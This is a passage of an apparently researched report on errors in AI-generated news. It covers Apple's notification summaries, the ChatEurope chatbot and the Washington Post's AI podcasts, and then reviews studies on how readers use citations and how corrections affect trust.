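In late 2024 Apple added a feature to its newer iPhones that condensed several notifications from one app into a single line. In December, the week the feature reached the UK, one such line appeared under BBC News's name and began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. Police had arrested him over the killing of Brian Thompson, an American health insurance executive. The BBC complained to Apple and reported that the rest of the line, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

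Three weeks earlier, a summary of three New York Times alerts had apparently started with "Netanyahu arrested", although the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at ProPublica, an American investigative outlet, posted a screenshot of the summary, which the BBC could not verify. Other summaries with the BBC's logo said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before it was played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

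Apple first declined to comment, then promised to label the summaries more clearly, though they already carried a small icon. A clearer label would have told readers that software had written the line, but the false claim would still have appeared under the BBC's name. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported that in January 2025 Apple withdrew the summaries for news and entertainment apps and kept them for other apps. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders said the episode showed the danger of rushing out new features, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

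Two technical explanations for the errors circulated. Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that the phone itself wrote the summaries, using a model with about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models behind the main AI assistants are far larger. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* attributed the errors to the input, because the software had to shorten a notification that was already short and could not open the article behind it.

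The lack of input may explain summaries that make no sense, but it is a poor explanation for "Netanyahu arrested". If the alert mentioned a warrant, as it almost certainly did, the model had the correct fact in its input and left out the word "warrant", an error that an entailment check could have caught.

Apple brought the summaries back for news in iOS 26, released in September 2025, although the BBC had asked it not to. Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26* reported that Apple said it had improved their quality. In a test version that July, users could choose which kinds of app to include, and only the news option had a warning. The warning, in red, said that summarising "may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. Readers must therefore check the summaries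 themselves, even though they see them on a lock screen and probably wanted them to save time.

heise online found the revived summaries odd more than false. One read "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence".

Apple has since changed the models again. Many AI features in iOS 27, released in September 2026, run on what *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) calls the next generation of Apple Intelligence, the company's family of AI tools. *Apple Intelligence finally got smart* (Lane, 2026), a post on the blog of the notification company Courier, describes the AI that summarises notifications as "now genuinely capable". Lane wrote the post in July, before the release, so it is weak evidence about what iPhone owners now see.

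Four false alerts made the news, out of an unknown number of summaries. Each phone generates its own summaries, and nobody outside Apple can collect them. People are also more likely to notice and share an error about a famous murder suspect than a muddled line about interest rates. The case proves that the feature put false claims under publishers' names, but not how often it did so before the withdrawal or whether the newer models do better.

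### ChatEurope's closed archive

ChatEurope is an EU-funded news site with a chatbot, launched in July 2025 by 15 partners, mostly media organisations such as the news agencies AFP and dpa. The chatbot answers questions about Europe only from the partners' articles and links to the ones it used. Limiting the sources this way rules out satire, propaganda sites and paid promotion, all of which have misled assistants that search the whole web.

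ChatEurope, an EU-funded news chatbot, gave outdated and irrelevant answers shortly after its launch. When a reporter asked, "What's going on in Germany?", it gave a long answer about protecting wolves. The Decoder's *EU-funded ChatEurope news chatbot delivers outdated and incorrect answers* lists several more failures. Asked about threats to Europe, the chatbot named air pollution, used sources from 2018 and did not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A question about Russia and Ukraine led to an article from 31 December 2024 about gas transit. Answers about German politics included outdated election results. ChatGPT, using its o3 model and web search, gave a timely answer to the first question.

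The reporter found errors within five minutes, which suggests that they were common, but a handful of questions is too few to estimate an error rate. The questions were also broad. Without a subject or date to match, a search has little basis for ranking this week's coalition dispute above last year's news about wolves.

The partners soon acknowledged the problem. In an interview that September for The Fix's *Meet ChatEurope, the new innovative chatbot for European news* (2025), the project team called the chatbot an early experiment with a limited database. DW, one of the partners, conceded in its blog post *ChatEurope* that the chatbot had "under-delivered at first" but said testing and feedback had made it much better. In mid-2026 ChatEurope (2026) announced that the chatbot would also draw on Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

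On 3 December 2026 ChatEurope (2026) published an account of its first 16 months, during which the chatbot received almost 89,700 messages. The team first used the fastest language model available, but its answers left out details from the articles. The team judged that a slower, more capable model gave markedly better answers.

The team also found that the chatbot did best when a question named a subject, a place and a period. With general questions, it is still more likely to use articles from the wrong period, the weakness The Decoder found. This matters most for requests to summarise current events, which make up about 8% of the questions. Another 12% ask for explanation or context, and only about 1% ask the chatbot to check a fact or rumour.

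Other problems come from the chatbot's design. The articles appear in seven languages and the chatbot answers in all 24 official EU languages, so in at least 17 of them it must translate everything. Translation and transcription errors persist, especially in the names of people and places. Users also want answers about their own circumstances, such as how a rule applies to someone who has moved to another EU country, but news articles rarely contain such answers.

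A closed archive therefore keeps out unreliable pages but not outdated ones, and it leaves gaps, though a larger archive should leave fewer. NewsGuard now runs its own chatbot, limited to about 12,000 sources that its journalists rate as generally reliable. A rating for a whole site cannot show whether a particular article is accurate or up to date. NewsGuard expanded the service to five European countries in September 2026, according to *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The chatbot gives NewsGuard a further commercial interest in its audits of competitors.

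The ChatEurope case does not separate the effect of the closed archive from the effects of the model, the search method and a year of repairs. The project could test the archive's effect by running two versions of the chatbot on the same model, one using the archive and the other the open web, and having journalists grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. About 200 answers from each version would probably be enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%. The chatbot has received an average of about 5,600 messages a month, so finding the questions would be easy.

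### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025 The Washington Post introduced "Your Personal Podcast", which turns its articles into a conversation between AI voices. Users of the paper's app choose the topics, length and hosts. The voices imitate hesitation with "ums" and pauses.

*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff found misattributed and invented quotations within 48 hours of the launch. Some episodes added commentary or presented a source's opinion as the Post's own. Karen Pensiero, the Post's head of standards, told colleagues that the errors were "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wanted the tool pulled immediately. Futurism's *Post Waste* reports that a listener, the writer Jane Rosenzweig, complained that a host had announced a discussion of whether people with intellectual disabilities should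 be executed and gave the context only later.

The company had known about the errors beforehand. Between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of internal tests, according to documents described in *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025). Testers had to fail any script they weren't sure was publishable. The internal review concluded that small changes to the prompts were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes". The product team still recommended releasing the tool, with a label warning that it was unfinished and could make errors.

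The failure rate covers more than factual errors, because a tester could reject a script for its tone or a mispronounced name. The instruction to fail doubtful cases must also have raised the total. The rate is still striking, because the software started from articles that the Post had already edited and did no web search. The errors must have come mainly from rewriting the articles as conversation. Matching quotations against the original articles would have flagged the invented ones, provided the script marked where quotations began and ended.

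Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* reported that the Post's product team had also built an algorithm to score factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the voices and how engaging the podcast was. If the algorithm combined these into one score, a lively script could have offset a false quotation. An editor would stop publication over a false quotation, however good the rest was.

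A spokesperson defended the release as a normal stage of development, in which products launch fully only if the test version succeeds. This is standard practice for software, but people who hear an invented quotation in a test version are still hearing it from The Washington Post. Some in the newsroom told Tani that a journalist who made such errors could lose their job.

In February 2026 the Post laid off more than 300 of its 800 newsroom staff and nearly all of its audio department, according to Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs*. The AI podcast apparently continued after the layoffs, as *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences* (McQuarrie, 2026) still described it as available in June.

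The Post also offers Ask The Post AI, a chatbot that answers readers' questions about the news. Tani reports that the chatbot can make basic errors but does not say how often it makes them.

### Where an editor can step in

Every listener to a personalised podcast may get a different script. If the Post offered 20 stories a day and each listener chose four, there would be 4,845 possible selections, before counting different lengths and hosts, which is more than any newsroom could read. The Post could instead have the software write one segment per story at each of three lengths, have editors approve those 60 segments, and let the app combine only approved ones. Listeners would lose some of the smooth conversation between topics, but that is also where the software might add comments of its own.

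Most publishers have kept AI text where an editor can see it before publication. Tani reports that The New York Times introduced staff tools that could eventually write social media posts, headlines for search engines and some code, and that The Wall Street Journal has used AI to summarise stories written by people. Business Insider went further and published stories that an AI tool had drafted and a person had edited. By December 2025 it had published fewer than a dozen, one of which carried a minor correction. These are too few to say much about their accuracy.

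In *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (November 2026), McBride called NPR's adoption of AI "cautious and deliberate". But editors may soon be unable to read everything. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, 20 media managers explained how they were reshaping their workflows and output as human oversight came under increasing pressure.

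A guideline may tell staff to read AI text before publishing it, but a busy editor can skip that step. Publishing software can block the text until a named editor has approved it. Even then, someone needs the authority to stop a release. The Post's testers gave most of the scripts failing grades, and the company released the product anyway.

Newsrooms have less time to approve an assistant's answers in advance, because the reader is waiting. ChatEurope received about 184 messages a day. At ten minutes each, checking every answer would take about 31 hours a day, or four people on full shifts, and some answers in the EBU audit took far longer than ten minutes to check. Checking one answer in 20 after it has been sent would take about an hour and a half a day and produce roughly 275 checked answers a month, enough to estimate an error rate of around 20% to within five percentage points.

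Such a sample would also reveal problems that users don't report. ChatEurope's team acknowledges that some faults go unnoticed because the chatbot cannot detect when someone leaves a conversation without giving feedback.

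## How readers use citations and respond to corrections

A link beside a claim lets a reader catch a mistake that editors and programs missed, but only if the reader opens the page. Browsing records suggest that few people do, at least in ordinary web searches.

### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on 900 American adults who let Pew track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. Although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, people clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. At that rate, if a summary misrepresented one of its sources to 1,000 people, about ten would open any of its links, and some of those would open a link to a different source.

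The true rate could be slightly higher, because Pew recorded only the first three sources in each summary. It also reran the searches in April, and Google may have changed some of the summaries by then. Only 5% of the summaries linked to a news site, so few of these searches were about the news.

People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the gap remained after they accounted for the type of query and each person's habits. They caution that their data cannot show whether the summaries caused the gap.

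An experiment gives stronger evidence that they do. In January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen had Americans install a browser extension that removed Google's AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). On searches that would normally produce an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who did not. This 38% fall came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. Both groups were equally satisfied with their searches. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a later account of the experiment, adds that people who clicked after seeing an Overview spent no longer on the sites they visited, so there is no sign that they were checking more carefully.

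People go from ChatGPT to other sites even less often than they do from Google. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) analysed the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The ChatGPT rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7% as OpenAI extended web search to more users. Many ChatGPT sessions probably needed no source, because people also use it to write letters and code.

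Shi and colleagues also found that 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it, compared with 9.6% for Google. That comparison exaggerates the difference because the average household had about seven ChatGPT sessions in ten months and more than 200 Google searches. With a 5.4% chance of a click in each session, a household with seven sessions would have a 68% chance of never clicking.

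Readers of a newspaper's own site behave differently. In October and November 2024, before launching Ask The Post AI, The Washington Post tested AI answers in its site search. A random group of readers saw an answer citing up to five Post articles above the usual results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which analysed records from 37,561 readers, found that about 14% of that group's searches led straight to a cited article. These readers had come to the Post for its journalism and could read the cited articles without leaving the site. The share of searches leading to a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, so fewer searches led directly to any article. But readers in the group searched 29% more often and read slightly more articles each.

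People say they click through to sources more often than browsing records suggest. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so that is nearly half of those users. Some may be overstating how often they click, but people who ask chatbots about the news may also check sources more than people who use chatbots for other tasks. Chatbot news users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify a story.

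### Trust in answers with citations

Citations can reassure readers who never open them. In a March 2024 experiment for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For part of the group, the researchers took the links at random from other people's questions.

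Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, but that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though by less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so they must have read the cited pages for even fewer answers.

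When participants checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A quick look apparently removed the benefit of such a citation. The study's statistical tests treat roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results are less certain than they appear.

A familiar name probably affects readers' trust more than the number of links. The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, commissioned an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that more than 90% trusted an AI answer when they completely trusted its source. The figure was about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and about 10% for one they completely distrusted. The association has an interest in showing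 that its members' names are valuable to AI companies, and people who trust news outlets may also trust AI more. An experiment that attached different outlets' names to the same answer would test whether the names themselves affect trust.

The BBC wrote in its first audit that its internal research had found people more likely to trust an answer that cites a trusted news brand, even when the answer was wrong. If so, misattributing a claim to an outlet would also make readers more likely to believe it. Frequent citation was a poor guide to accuracy in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, so a citation is a weak sign that an answer is accurate.

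### Whom readers blame

Ipsos surveyed 2,000 people in the UK for the BBC in May 2025. Just over a third trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and about half of those under 35 did. According to BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), 84% said a factual error would greatly affect their trust in an AI summary, and 76% said the same of a sourcing error.

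Errors in an AI summary can also reduce trust in the outlet whose reporting it used. The EBU reports that 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. These respondents were predicting their own reactions, and the survey did not track whether seeing faulty summaries over time changed their reading habits.

The share of people who blame a news outlet for errors in AI-generated news depends on the question. When Ipsos asked whether the news source should be held responsible for such errors, 35% instinctively agreed. When it asked who was at fault for an error, 13% named news providers, 20% the technology and 18% the companies behind it. The first question is a better measure of whether people think an outlet has some responsibility, and the second of whom they would blame first.

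In discussions with 36 people, Ipsos found that the kind of mistake also affected whom they blamed. Participants tended to blame the AI tool for a wrong date, but they were more likely to question the cited outlet if an error changed the meaning of a story. Some thought journalists should review whatever an assistant wrote from their work, but outlets cannot do this because they never see most of the answers.

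### How corrections affect beliefs and trust

In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues tested how readers respond when an outlet admits a mistake. Participants saw simulated Twitter feeds in which a news organisation reported a false story about the Islamic State group. Later, some saw the organisation retract the story, some saw a third party question it, some saw both, and some saw neither. The study had 2,862 participants, according to a summary, also titled *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), by News Co/Lab, a journalism project that took part in the research.

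The retraction made people's beliefs more accurate than the third party's doubts did, but it also reduced trust in the outlet. The loss of trust was small compared with the gain in accuracy, and it may not be a harm, because a reader who learns that an outlet published a false story has a reason to trust it a little less. Still, an outlet that corrects a mistake loses trust it would have kept by staying silent, at least until somebody else exposed the mistake.

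Journalists who correct other people's claims can lose trust too. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 participants, in which political fact-checks reduced false beliefs but also made people trust the news less and see it as more biased. The effect was strongest when the fact-check rejected a claim that suited the reader's politics. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes another study with a similar result. The study's researchers suggest giving more detail and avoiding attention-grabbing "debunking" language, but had not tested whether this helps.

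In the BBC and Ipsos survey, half of the participants saw a note saying that journalists had checked an AI summary and found errors of a certain kind. Once people knew that summaries might contain mistakes, the share who instinctively rejected the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 points. The note resembled a correction but did not give the right facts, so it could make readers more wary without making them better informed. Freitag and colleagues' results suggest that a specific correction would improve accuracy more.

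### Why an assistant's mistake is hard to correct

A newspaper can attach a correction to the article that contained the mistake, but an assistant's private answer has no public page to correct. Someone else who asks the same question may get a correct answer, the same error or a different one, as happened when Full Fact asked Grok about Zohran Mamdani a second time.

This variation makes errors hard to confirm. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) studies how much AI search results change when someone repeats a query. Suppose an assistant misquotes a politician in one answer out of ten. An outlet that asks the question ten times has a 35% chance of missing the misquotation. It would need to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The company has the same difficulty checking a fix, since ten correct answers would not show that the problem was gone.

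### What could replace a published correction

A company could notify account holders who received a wrong answer, because their conversations are stored. Finding the affected answers would be easier than catching the mistake beforehand, since the software could search for a known false claim. A notice would be most useful when someone might still act on the answer, as with the out-of-date deadline for fixing an Arizona mail ballot. It would miss people who use ChatGPT without an account, which OpenAI has allowed for web searches since February 2025. Searching old conversations would also reduce users' privacy.

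The changes that Google and Microsoft made after NPR's test help only people who ask later. The published accounts do not mention any message to people who had already read the false version. A company that sent such messages would lose trust by telling customers about errors they had not noticed, while a competitor that stayed silent would avoid that loss.

Public error logs exist, but outsiders such as Full Fact and the OECD keep the best-known ones. ChatEurope has published an account of its own chatbot's weaknesses, but not a list of wrong answers. A company could log errors without exposing private conversations by publishing the false claim, the correct fact and the dates when the assistant gave the wrong answer. The length of these logs would be a poor way to rank companies, because the most careful company might have the longest.

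European regulation may open some private answers to inspection. Shi and colleagues note that in August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act. The law requires designated services to assess the risks they create, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to certain data. Researchers could use this access to measure how often wrong answers about the news occur in real use, though the law does not require the services to correct them.

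Channels for complaints are mostly informal. Users of the main assistants can rate or report an answer, but they are not told whether it was wrong. Publishers have complained directly, with mixed results. Apple took about a month to act on the BBC's complaint about its news summaries, and later brought the summaries back. The EBU is talking to technology companies on its members' behalf, and in October 2025 it invited them into a "formal dialogue" on standards. A useful channel would give each publisher a named contact, a deadline for a reply and a record of what the company changed.

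Letting publishers withdraw their work does not solve the same problem. Google plans to test new controls for publishers in the UK before introducing them worldwide, according to Stronach's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*. An outlet that opts out might stop a summary from misquoting its page, but the summary could still take the misquotation from another site, and the outlet's correct version would no longer be among the sources.

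Tracking updates to cited articles is the easiest of these steps to automate. News agencies already send corrections to the outlets that use their copy, and a licensing agreement could require them to do the same for an AI company. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to software, includes a field for corrections. An assistant could check that field, or compare the page with the version it had read, and mark any saved answer that relied on the old text. Readers would see the mark if they reopened the conversation, but others would need a notice.

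Such a system could pass on only the corrections that publishers make, and newspapers correct only about 2% of their flawed stories. It also would not fix errors the assistant introduced itself, because the source article was correct.
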